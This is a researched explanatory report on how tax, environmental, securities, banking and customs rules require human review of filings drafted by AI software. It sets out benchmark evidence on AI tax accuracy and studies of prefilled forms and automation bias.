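The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), published *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer* on 28 January 2026. HMRC expects developers to build in "strong human oversight and control" at appropriate stages. Software should prompt users to check results where needed, let them correct errors, flag nuanced rules and complex cases, and remind them that they are responsible for the accuracy of their returns. Developers should also be open about how humans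 review the model's results.

This guidance suits the student loan deduction because software that followed it would flag the question of who owes the debt. But the phrases "at appropriate stages" and "where needed" leave the developer a lot of discretion, and HMRC does not say that submission must wait for explicit approval.

HMRC (2026) set out a plan for stricter software standards on 26 March. About 90% of returns came through third-party software in 2024 to 2025. The plan's five themes are product integrity, supporting correct outcomes, data accountability, error management, and preventing misuse and fraud. The most relevant proposal for an approval gate is a clear audit trail of user actions and system events, which would let HMRC see whether a person or the software made a change, and when.

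The plan introduces no enforceable requirements yet. HMRC intended to draft the standards with the industry until autumn 2026, test them into early 2027, and refine them in mid to late 2027, with a transition period to follow. Developers must already follow the terms of use for HMRC's Developer Hub, through which many products connect to its systems, and HMRC can suspend or remove their access for a breach. HMRC also bans sharing sign-in details and browser automation, but these bans do not cover who reviews a return.

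### Software that makes review optional

*Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes tax software that can prepare and submit a filing automatically and that a firm can configure to make human review optional. PCRT (Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation) is a set of standards that several UK professional bodies apply to their members.

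The bodies do not forbid such software or tell firms to leave the review switched on. They advise members to understand what the software can automate and what options it offers for an "appropriate review" of the data and the submission. But elsewhere in the guidance, they tell members to treat AI output as a junior colleague's work and review it with appropriate scepticism. Letting software send returns unread would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

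Members must also be able to explain a conclusion if the client asks, even when AI produced the work. This is a useful test of whether a review was good enough. If the taxpayer asks why her return claims a deduction for the loan, saying that the software found the payments doesn't explain why she is entitled to it.

### Australia's duty to find out the facts

In Australia, the Tax Practitioners Board registers and regulates tax agents under the Tax Agent Services Act 2009. The Act's code of conduct requires agents to take reasonable care both to ascertain a client's state of affairs, where it is relevant to a statement they make for the client, and to apply the tax law correctly. An agent claiming a deduction would have to take reasonable care over the facts behind it, even if software had drafted the claim.

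The Tax Practitioners Board issued its final guidance on AI, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and the Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), on 22 July. The board states that the guidance creates no obligations beyond existing law and that agents remain ultimately responsible for their services. It advises agents to verify AI output at each step of the workflow and document what they did. This goes further than the IRS or HMRC on when to check. If software had also sorted the documents and classified the payments, checking only the finished return would not follow this advice.

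Brownlee (2026), in *TPB's AI guidance fails to address most significant compliance risk, warns NTAA*, reports that the National Tax and Accountants' Association criticised the draft guidance for saying too little about the AI that accountants are most likely to meet, which is built into software they already use. The final guidance lists such features among the kinds of AI it covers but gives no detailed instructions for them. This omission matters because an accountant who buys an AI tax agent knows she has to check its work, but she may not notice when an update to her usual program starts classifying payments for her.

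### Which rules are binding

These rules differ in force, and a vendor's claim to "comply with the guidance" can hide the difference.

| Rule | Force | Who must follow it | Consequence of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US perjury declarations | Law | Taxpayers and preparers | Penalties for perjury |
| Publication 1345 | Condition of taking part in electronic filing | Filing firms and developers | The IRS can suspend or expel a firm |
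| Circular 230 | Law | Practitioners | Discipline by OPR |
| Alert 2026-19 | OPR's explanation of Circular 230 | Practitioners | None of its own; Circular 230 applies |
| Developer Hub terms of use | Condition of access | UK software developers that use the hub | HMRC can remove access |
| HMRC's AI guidance | Stated expectation | UK software developers | None stated |
| ICAEW's guidance on PCRT | Professional duty | Members of the UK bodies | Disciplinary process for breaching PCRT |
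| Australian code of conduct | Law | Registered tax agents | Action under the Tax Agent Services Act |

The rules for tax professionals give little protection to a taxpayer who prepares her own US return with consumer software. No practitioner reviews her work, so she depends on her own declaration and on how well the developer designed the product.

### How deep must the review go?

None of these rules sets a minimum time for reviewing an ordinary return or lists the documents a reviewer must open. The IRS comes closest in two special cases. Paid preparers who claim head-of-household status or certain credits for a client, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, must complete worksheets and keep records. At IRS-sponsored volunteer tax-help sites, every return must go through a quality review before electronic filing. A commercial firm that claims a student loan deduction for a client falls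 under neither requirement.

It makes sense to leave the standard open, because a fixed review time would be too long for a return with one wage statement and too short for one with three rental properties. The Tax Practitioners Board accordingly states that no set formula defines reasonable care. It considers the nature of the service, whether the agent checked the output before relying on it, and whether the task needed independent verification. The UK bodies recommend a risk-based approach for similar reasons.

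The rules don't define "reasonable care" precisely, so an accountant may learn that her review was too shallow only after something goes wrong. Developers can make software wait for a signature, but they can't easily make it wait until someone has taken reasonable care. They will naturally build the signature requirement, which the rules define precisely.

Records can narrow this gap. OPR and the Australian board both want firms to document their procedures, and ICAEW suggests keeping source pages and screenshots of prompts as evidence of reasonable care. A note that the client confirmed she had signed the loan contract, with a copy attached, is much better evidence than a logged click on "approve".

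### Who pays when approved output is wrong?

Suppose the taxpayer approves the amended return with the false deduction, and the IRS later finds out. She has to pay the $440 difference, which puts her where a correct return would have. The software's mistake costs her any interest and penalties the IRS adds, plus the fee for another amendment.

The IRS collects the tax from the taxpayer, no matter who drafted the return. A paid preparer or software company may face separate penalties. In Publication 1345, the IRS classes corrections of transposed digits, misplaced entries, spelling mistakes and arithmetic as mechanical, and all other changes as substantive. If a developer's product substantively alters a return, the IRS may hold the developer liable for preparer penalties. It cites as precedent a 1985 ruling in which it treated a software developer as a tax return preparer.

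On this test, adding either $640 of unreported interest or a $2,000 deduction is a substantive change, so the software in the running example does the kind of work that can make its developer a preparer. But Publication 1345 does not address a product that only proposes the change and leaves the taxpayer to accept it. A developer could argue that the taxpayer altered the return herself, and the IRS could reply that she relied on the product to know what to alter. The 1985 ruling predates this kind of software by decades, so the approval click may not protect developers.

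Preparer penalties go to the government, and professional discipline doesn't reimburse the taxpayer. To recover her costs, she would need a claim against the firm or the vendor, or a guarantee that covers the mistake. A guarantee of accurate data entry might not cover a loan that was entered accurately but belonged to someone else.

OPR's alert includes one case in which a client got money back, though it concerned a report and not a tax return. Deloitte Australia prepared and put its name to a report for the Australian government that contained invented quotes and references to books and papers, some of which did not exist. The firm agreed to refund part of its fee, according to Current Federal Tax Developments.

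The strength of the taxpayer's complaint against the vendor or the firm may depend on what the software asked her. If it asked whether she had signed the loan contract and she wrongly answered yes, she will find it hard to blame anyone else for the deduction. If it never asked, her complaint is stronger, but she will still owe the IRS the same $440.

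## What do other regulated filings and general AI laws require?

US tax rules cover the taxpayer's signature in detail but don't specify how carefully the taxpayer must read the return. Other regulated filings divide the work differently. The table compares four US regimes.

| Filing | Who approves | What the approver must be able to see | What the approver attests | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
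| Water-permit report | A senior company officer, or a representative the officer has authorised in writing | The report in readable form and the certification statement | It is true to the best of her knowledge, after asking those responsible for the data | The authority's copy of what it received |
| Quarterly or annual company report | The chief executive and the chief financial officer, in person | The report, which both must state they have reviewed | No material misstatement that they know of, and controls they have evaluated | Certifications filed with the report |
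| Suspicious activity report | The bank, under its own procedures | Not specified | No certification under penalty of perjury | The report and supporting documents, for five years |
| Customs entry | The importer or its agent, often a licensed broker | Not specified | It is true and correct to the best of her knowledge and belief | Entry records, for five years |

### Environmental reports

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets out the conditions for a valid approval most fully. Its Cross-Media Electronic Reporting Rule (CROMERR) covers electronic reports to the EPA and to the states, tribes and local governments that run federal environmental programmes. *CROMERR 101*, the EPA's training course for those governments, describes the aim as keeping the same responsibility and accountability as on paper. CROMERR therefore leaves the choice of signatory to other rules, and if a paper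 report needs a particular person's signature, so does the electronic version.

Suppose a factory discharges treated water into a river under a permit. Software compiles the monthly report, finds one copper reading ten times higher than the others, and proposes leaving it out as a sensor fault. The permit rule, in eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, allows a senior company officer to sign the report or authorise a representative in writing. The representative must be responsible for the facility's overall operation or the company's environmental matters, which allows a plant manager to sign but rules out a software agent.

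CROMERR then governs how she signs. According to eCFR's *What are the requirements authorized state, tribe, and local programs' reporting systems*, the authority's receiving system must be able to prove in court that:

- the manager had the opportunity to review the content in human-readable form;
- she could read the certification statement when she signed, including any warning of criminal penalties;
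- nobody could alter the report after she signed it without detection;
- she submitted it "knowingly and not by accident";
- she had the opportunity to review the authority's copy and repudiate the report.

A system that sends the report on Friday unless she objects would have trouble meeting the fourth condition. If she were on holiday, the authority would struggle to prove that she had knowingly submitted it.

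The authority's copy is called the copy of record. EPA's *Lesson 6* explains that it must contain the same information as the submission, document any later change, and include the signatures and the time of receipt. It should also preserve evidence of how the report looked to the signer. For example, if the system stores only raw data, EPA's *Lesson 8* advises keeping the style sheet that turned the data into a readable page.

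These rules apply to the authority's system, not to the software that drafts the report. If that software had removed the copper reading, the manager would sign a legible report with that reading missing, and the copy of record would preserve the omission. She could catch it only if she saw the proposed deletion before the report was final.

The certification on a water-permit report gives her a reason to ask, because she declares in it that she has inquired of the people who manage the reporting system or gathered the information. In this case she could ask the technician whether the sensor had failed that day. She also declares that the system is designed to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate" the information. A company could probably make that statement if qualified staff configured the software and checked its output, but the statement would be hard to defend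 if software did all the gathering and evaluating and nobody checked it.

Under eCFR's *Cross-Media Electronic Reporting* (2005), a signature is valid only if it comes from a code or other device that the signer alone is entitled to use, and the device is compromised if another person can use it. If the manager gives her password to a software agent and the vendor's staff can read it, her signatures are in doubt. But under the same rule, proof that someone used the device is enough to establish that its owner intended to sign, so the authority could hold her to a report that the agent sent without her knowledge.

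The receiving system must send an acknowledgement to at least one address that does not share access controls with the account used to submit. The acknowledgement might warn her in time, but she may never see it if the agent also manages her email.

CROMERR, the EPA's electronic reporting rule, requires that signers have an opportunity to review what they are signing, but it doesn't require proof that they did. In one arrangement the EPA describes, the signer logs in, can view the report and the certification, re-enters her password and presses a submit button. She could do this in a minute without noticing that the report is missing a reading.

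### Company reports

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires company officers to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, not just that they had the opportunity to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied the section to a company's principal executive and financial officers in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. Each officer must also certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the financial statements fairly present the company's position.

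The officers must sign the certification themselves. The current rule in eCFR bars anyone from signing for an officer under a power of attorney "or other form of confirming authority", which presumably rules out signing by software too. A US taxpayer, by contrast, can let her accountant enter the PIN that signs her return. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2002) also quotes the SEC's instruction that nobody may change the wording of the certification "in any respect", so an officer cannot add that software produced some of the figures.

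Section 906 adds a second certification for reports that contain financial statements, and both officers may sign the same document. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. For a wilful violation, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years.

No chief financial officer can check every entry behind a large company's accounts. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals with this by making the signing officers responsible for the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to them, and requiring them to evaluate how well these work. Suppose software reclassifies a $3 million repair bill as an investment, which raises the quarter's profit. The chief financial officer may never see that entry, so the reliability of her certification depends on a control that sends such a change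 to an accountant who knows what the repair involved. A large company therefore needs approval steps well below the officer who signs.

The SEC's staff have been reluctant to set detailed rules for AI in financial reporting. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said in a June 2026 talk that the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. He asked whether managers knew what AI their outside providers used and whether they kept up with the tools their own employees were introducing. Only a small group of people used to be able to change a company's financial systems, but companies now encourage staff at every level to experiment, so a control that worked in January may miss a tool adopted in March.

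Dusza also said his office might issue reminders about AI over the next few months, though he made no promise. On 3 December 2026, chief accountant Kurt Hohl published a statement on "super intelligence" in financial reporting. The SEC now uses that term for AI because of an executive order, and the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* notes that the legal standards have not changed. According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), the statement says that a human must always stand behind the numbers and that management cannot transfer its responsibility to technology providers. It also says that companies use AI mainly for accounting research and document review, though some have begun using it for closing the books, consolidation and internal controls.

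The statement settles who is responsible. According to press accounts, it leaves companies to decide how a human should check a particular figure. This is consistent with Dusza's remarks but offers little guidance for designing a review screen.

### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve money laundering or certain other offences. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that prompt a report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

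The Bank Secrecy Act rules do not require a named officer to certify that a suspicious activity report is true. An officer would find that hard to certify, since the bank is reporting a suspicion and may never learn whether a crime took place. Examiners concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding what to report. Federal law also protects the bank from civil liability to the customer for making the report.

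Human review serves a different purpose when the filing is secret. In the student loan example, approval lets the taxpayer supply the missing fact. A bank may ask a customer about a transaction, but it must not tell him that it has filed a report about him. Suppose software drafts a report about a man because he deposits several thousand dollars in cash at the start of every month. He may be a landlord whose tenants pay in cash. He can't correct a report he doesn't know about, so only the bank's analyst can find this out before the report goes to FinCEN.

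Banks also have a reason to report too much. A missed report can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary one wastes little more than the time spent writing it. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 fiscal year. If software can draft the narrative with almost no staff time, that number could rise further, and investigators would have to search through more reports to find the useful ones. An approver here needs to consider whether the bank should file at all, which is seldom in question for an annual tax return.

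### Customs entries

Anyone importing goods into the United States must declare the goods' value, origin and tariff classification. The law requires importers to use reasonable care, and the importer or its agent must certify each electronic transmission as true and correct to the best of their knowledge and belief. Many importers give a licensed customs broker a power of attorney to do this.

A US customs broker does not have to read every entry personally. Regulations require the broker to exercise "responsible supervision and control", which means enough supervision to ensure that the broker's customs business is done properly and that employees provide substantially the same quality of service the law requires of the broker. US Customs and Border Protection considers factors such as staff training, written instructions, the share of entries it rejects, and how often a licensed broker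 audits the work.

This standard is the closest of the four to supervising software by checking a sample of its work, although it was written with employees in mind. A broker could give the software written limits, check some of its entries each week and investigate rejections. Rejection rates alone would be a poor guide, because the customs computer could accept a wrong classification. For example, the US tariff charges a much lower duty on some jackets if they pass a water-resistance test, and software might choose the wrong classification if the invoice lists only "men's jacket, polyester". The importer knows whether the jackets passed, so the broker's instructions should require the software to request the test result.

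### Why the regimes differ

Rules on personal approval are stricter where people will rely on the exact figures. Investors trade on a company's results as soon as they appear, and a later correction cannot undo those trades. The SEC therefore favours a late report over an uncertified one. A company that cannot finish on time can give notice and take up to 5 more days for a quarterly report or 15 for an annual one.

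If a bank files a suspicious activity report late, the money could disappear, while an incomplete report still gives investigators a name and an account number. That justifies a lighter attestation, but not sending every draft unread. When a suspected crime needs immediate attention, the bank must telephone law enforcement and file the written report afterwards.

Environmental and customs rules also require the urgent part first and allow more time for the rest. A factory must generally give oral notice within 24 hours of a permit violation that may endanger health or the environment, and a written report within five days. An importer can get its goods released first and file the full entry summary within ten working days. It can then correct most errors electronically for up to 300 days after entry, as long as customs is not about to finalise the duty.

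If an authority accepts a short notice first, software could help send the few facts needed right away, and a person could approve the full filing later. This would partly solve the problem of an approver who is away when a deadline falls. The short notice still needs care, because a false alarm about copper in a river, for example, could close a water intake downstream.

Filing volume also affects what the rules require. Two officers can review four periodic reports a year, but a licensed broker may be responsible for thousands of entries a week, and reading each one would leave no time for the difficult classifications. Customs rules therefore regulate how the broker supervises the whole operation, while Sarbanes-Oxley requires officers to sign each report personally and take responsibility for the underlying controls.

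### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main human-oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Preparing a tax return, customs entry or company report for the filer is not on the list, so ordinary filing software is not high-risk. If a vendor also used the tax data to score customers for loans, its system would be high-risk for that purpose.

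Tax authorities' own software is also mostly outside the high-risk category. Under Recital 59 of the Act, systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not be classified as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The same applies to systems that financial intelligence units, which receive suspicious activity reports in the EU, use to analyse information as an administrative task.

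The EU AI Act would probably not cover a European scheme identical to Robodebt. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, which matches Robodebt's purpose. But the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, and Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule.

If filing software did count as high-risk, Article 14 would require its provider to design it so that people could oversee it effectively. They would have to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the software. Article 26 would require a firm using the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A taxpayer doing her own return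 would have no such duties, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so an approval gate is stricter than the Act's general rule. It expressly requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A provider could therefore argue that software meets Article 14 if it announces a submission and gives the taxpayer a week to stop it, although a regulator might reply that oversight is not effective if the taxpayer never sees the message.

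The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and postponed those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Filing software with a chat assistant has a lighter duty under Article 50. The provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

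### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right belongs to individuals, so a company cannot invoke it for its own filings.

Suppose the taxpayer lived in Ireland and her software filed a claim without asking her. She might argue that the software had made an automated decision about her, since the return would affect what she owed. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

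But Article 22 probably does not cover a return that software submits for a filer, at least when she authorised it. The return is her own statement to the authority, and software that follows her instructions acts for her. The authority's assessment is more naturally seen as the decision about her. This argument is weaker if the software went beyond her instructions.

Even if Article 22 applied, it would not necessarily require approval before submission. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or based on her explicit consent, provided she can obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She could be given these safeguards only after the return is submitted, when correcting an error would require an amended return.

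The article is more relevant to filings about someone else. A bank's report on the landlord could lead to an investigation or a frozen account, and he has given no instructions to anyone. But EU law does not clearly entitle him to a human check before the bank files the report. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automation to refuse or end a customer relationship, but that requirement does not cover the decision to file a report.

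## How often are automated proposals wrong, and do reviewers notice?

Laws that call for human intervention depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Several public tests measure how often AI gets a US tax return wrong. There is less evidence on how often people catch errors, and it comes mostly from experiments with prefilled tax forms, from medicine, and from programmers who supervise AI agents.

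### How TaxCalcBench scores a return

Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) released the first public benchmark for this task, *TaxCalcBench*. They work at Column Tax, which builds a conventional tax engine, so they have a commercial interest in finding that AI still needs one. Their method is easy to follow, though, and they published the code and data.

The benchmark has 51 invented federal returns for tax year 2024. They cover fairly simple situations, such as a single filer with wages or a married couple claiming a child credit. The model receives every fact it needs, already sorted and labelled, so it doesn't have to read documents or ask questions. It writes out the main tax form line by line, and a program compares the most important lines with the tax engine's output. A return passes the strict test only if all these lines match exactly. A lenient version allows each line to be off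 by up to $5.

Four models each attempted every return four times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed the strict test on 66 of 204 attempts (32%) and the lenient test on 106 (52%). It got about 81% of individual lines right. The pass rates are lower because lines on a tax form depend on each other, so one early mistake can spoil a whole return.

Some of the mistakes were trivial. The IRS tells people with taxable income under $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, but the models often applied the bracket percentages instead, which in one case gave $2,789 rather than $2,792. Other mistakes were serious, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong federal poverty level to calculate a health insurance credit and also confused the lines of the form, which made the tax due wrong.

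These results are out of date. Developers have replaced all four models, and an agent in 2026 can run calculations in code or send them to a tax engine.

### What newer models get wrong

In March 2026 the New York Times published its own test of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) reprinted. The newspaper gave the chatbots eight fictional tax situations from the training materials of TaxSlayer, a tax-filing service. On average, they missed the correct refund or amount owed by more than $2,000. The results improved when reporters used the most advanced models and sorted the finances by tax document first, but most taxpayers can't do that sorting themselves.

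An average from eight cases is weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong, because a few huge errors could produce it. The test also used general chatbots, whereas the products that accountants buy usually connect a model to established tax software.

A newer benchmark from Columbia University, DAPLab's *TaxLab*, comes closer to what a tax agent has to do. It has 55 invented returns for tax year 2025, all reviewed by a CPA. The agent gets some of the facts, a library of IRS guidance, an empty workbook and 30 minutes. It must get the other facts from a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked, so an agent that didn't ask who signed a loan contract, for example, would never find out.

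DAPLab tested nine models, including several from September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome on 81.8% of returns, the highest share, and filled in 91.9% of the key fields correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64% of returns, also the highest share. Accuracy has clearly improved since 2025, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

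A reviewer can't tell from a correct refund that the rest of the return is right. Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right on 81.8% of returns but every key field right on at most 64%, so on at least 17.8% of returns the final outcome was correct but at least one key field was wrong. A taxpayer who saw only the totals on Form 8879 could easily sign such a return.

How often automated proposals are wrong depends heavily on the task. In April 2026, *Realm*, a benchmark from the AI evaluation company micro1, tested three models on full sets of documents without hints about which forms to use. The models passed about 50% of the checks on copying a value to the correct line, 40% on intermediate calculations and 23% on final figures such as the refund. The copying score is probably low partly because the models chose the wrong forms and so never entered some values.

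Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, found almost the reverse for research questions on US corporate tax. Calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. No model scored above 74% on the two hardest categories, preparing forms and working out which rules and rulings apply. Choosing the right rule may therefore remain a major problem for longer than arithmetic does.

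All of these benchmarks test questions or whole returns, so they give only a rough idea of how often a proposal to amend an existing return would be wrong. Amending can be easier because most of the return is already there, or harder because the software has to work out why the taxpayer left something off.

### Four kinds of error

An error rate is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know what kinds of error to look for. The table illustrates four kinds using the running example.

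| Kind of error | Example | How a reviewer could find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread document | The software reads $640 as $460 | Compare the figure with the bank statement |
| Wrong arithmetic | It works out 22% of $640 as $104.80 | Recalculate, or let a tax engine do so |
| Wrong law | It claims $3,000 of student loan interest, although the law allows at most $2,500 | Check the rule for the right year |
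| Missing fact | It assumes that the taxpayer signed the loan contract | Ask her, or read the contract |

Misreading is the easiest error to catch if the reviewer has the source document. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports that tax professionals have seen chatbots misread digits on tax forms. A reviewer who sees only the finished return would have no reason to doubt a misread figure such as $460.

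Errors of law are harder to catch because the reviewer has to know the rule or look it up. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that models with weak tax knowledge could invent rules or give wrong rates. Such answers may look no different from correct ones. In TaxCalcBench, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted a $1,212 early-withdrawal penalty from $1,222 of savings interest and reported $10. The correct return shows the full $1,222 and deducts the penalty on another line. Both methods can produce the same adjusted gross income, so checking the totals might not expose the mistake, but the return would not match the interest the bank reported.

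A missing fact leaves no trace on the return. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, NerdWallet staff asked three chatbots the same seven questions, and the chatbots made assumptions about who was asking. They also answered inconsistently when questions were repeated, so asking again might expose a doubtful claim, but it can't supply the missing fact.

Even a tax authority often lacks the facts it needs to draft an accurate return. In *Automatic Tax Filing*, Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022) simulated prefilling a large sample of US returns for 2019, using employers' and banks' reports and the previous year's return. They estimated that the IRS could have prefilled only 42% to 48% of returns accurately. Commercial software can do better if it also has access to bank records or receipts.

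### Can software find its own errors?

A second AI check can help when the evidence of an error is already in the file. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) produced 108 self-contradictory variants of 91 tax cases from an existing benchmark, including one in which a couple filed both jointly and separately. Six models had to calculate the tax, or return no answer if the facts did not determine it.

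The four models that had done best on the original cases rarely declined to answer the contradictory ones. They gave the same answer as for the original, with no warning, in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases. Sadowski and Chudziak then asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the original cases.

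That supports adding a separate check, as TaxGPT does with its second agent. If the taxpayer had uploaded a loan contract in her father's name, a model checking the file might well have detected the conflict with her deduction.

The same check was much less useful for missing facts. Across the six models, it flagged missing facts in 80% of the original cases. Many of those warnings were defensible, since the cases did leave out details, such as age, that a strict reader might want. Even so, an accountant who saw warnings that often would probably start to ignore them, including any about the loan.

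### Vendors' accuracy claims

A vendor can truthfully advertise high accuracy for software that gets many returns wrong. Suppose the software fills in 99% of fields correctly and each return has 50 fields. If errors occur independently, about 61% of returns would be entirely correct (0.99^50). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be higher, but a buyer still needs to know whether "99%" refers to fields or returns.

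She should also ask whether the figure describes the software alone. Magnetic's own reviewers correct its drafts before the accounting firm sees them, so a guarantee on the finished file covers their work too. She should also ask whether the software gets the same return right every time. Rivet, a vendor with its own benchmark, argues that agents can't yet be left to do all tax work because they may get a task right once but not reliably. Rivet is only one vendor, but TaxCalcBench also found that models were inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

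Buyers learn little from disclaimers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, described an informal Washington Post test in which chatbots from two leading tax preparation companies gave inaccurate or irrelevant first answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. Both companies had warned users to verify the answers, which is hard for people who asked because they didn't know.

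### Do people correct a prefilled return?

A prefilled tax return resembles a filing proposed by software because the person responsible did not enter the figures but can change them before filing. Researchers can insert a known error and count how many people leave it uncorrected.

In 2015 Fonseca and Grimshaw ran an online experiment with 554 people in the UK, described in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* Each participant received an invented taxpayer's income and expenses and completed a form with four fields. Participants kept the after-tax income, which was converted to real money at the end. The tax rate was 40%, the chance of an audit was at most 10%, and the penalty was half of any unpaid tax, so under-reporting paid off on average.

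The form came in several versions. One was blank, and in another the researchers had correctly prefilled the self-employment income. In a third they counted one payment twice, which made the income too high, and in a fourth they left one out, which made it too low.

Prefilling the field with the correct amount raised the share of people who reported that income correctly from 75% with a blank form to 99%. Compliance across the whole form rose only from just over two-thirds to 73%, because some people under-reported elsewhere, and this smaller rise could be due to chance.

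When the prefilled income was too high, 40% of participants declared too much overall, and 28 of them had left the wrong figure unchanged. The percentages imply a group of about 88, so nearly a third of the group missed or ignored the error. It reduced their pay by at least £5, when average earnings were just under £30. They had only four fields to check, and the correct figures were in the profile.

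When the prefilled income was too low, 43 people declared too little, and 27 of them had left the wrong figure unchanged. Only 15 of the 43 accepted the error but were honest everywhere else. The other 28 actively took advantage, for instance by keeping the low figure and also inflating their expenses, so most of the under-reporting was not simple inattention.

This experiment does not make clear whether people correct errors in their favour less often than errors that cost them. Its regression implies that about 46% of people filed a correct form when the error favoured them and 39% when it cost them. With roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

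In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues (2020) found that compliance was highest with correctly prefilled returns, followed by blank returns, then returns that overstated what people owed. It was lowest with returns that understated what they owed. Asking participants to confirm the accuracy of each amount improved compliance only when the return overstated what they owed.

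That result casts doubt on any approval screen that relies on a box marked "I confirm that this is correct". Confirmation seems to prompt people to look for money they are about to lose. The false loan deduction would give the taxpayer money, so the box would probably do little to stop it.

In *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021) ran two online experiments in the United States and found that prefilled returns could lower compliance compared with returns people completed themselves. Their explanation is that leaving a wrong figure alone feels less dishonest than typing it in.

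The design of the form can also discourage people from correcting errors. In one version of their experiment, Fonseca and Grimshaw locked the low figure, so participants had to tick a box before they could edit it and again to confirm the change. Participants who accepted the figure faced no extra steps. Compliance fell from about 46% to about 30%, again based on the regression. A warning that appeared only when someone entered a suspiciously low income worked better. It didn't significantly increase the number of honest filers, but it recovered about two-thirds of the tax lost because of the low figure.

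### Evidence from Finland and Denmark

In the mid-1990s Finland sent partly prefilled returns to some taxpayers, while others had to complete a full return. People with a prefilled return had to file only if some income was wrong or missing. In *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, Kotakorpi and Laamanen found that these taxpayers claimed more of the deductions that were prefilled, but claimed fewer of the other deductions and reported less income of their own accord.

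People seem to have paid attention to what was on the form and forgotten or ignored the rest. Fonseca and Grimshaw point out that the Finnish study had no audit data, so it can't distinguish honest forgetting from evasion. Tax software risks making a proposal with two changes look like a complete list. The taxpayer might check the $640 and the loan carefully and never think of the freelance payment she received in cash.

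*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tax audit experiment with more than 40,000 Danish filers. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that people reported themselves. This suggests that a reviewer can spend less time on a bank's own interest figure than on a deduction with no outside record. The experiment doesn't show that filers would have corrected a wrong figure from their bank.

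None of these studies used AI. A form prefilled by the tax authority also reveals what the authority knows, so a taxpayer who sees that a payment is missing may decide it is safe to leave it out. A proposal from the taxpayer's own software doesn't reveal this. An accountant reviewing a client's return doesn't receive the refund, so she is less tempted to leave an error in the client's favour, though she may still fail to notice it.

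### Automation bias among experts

Experts accept wrong suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

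Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of those scans wrong. The radiologists could see the evidence, while an accountant looking at a loan deduction may have only a list of payments.

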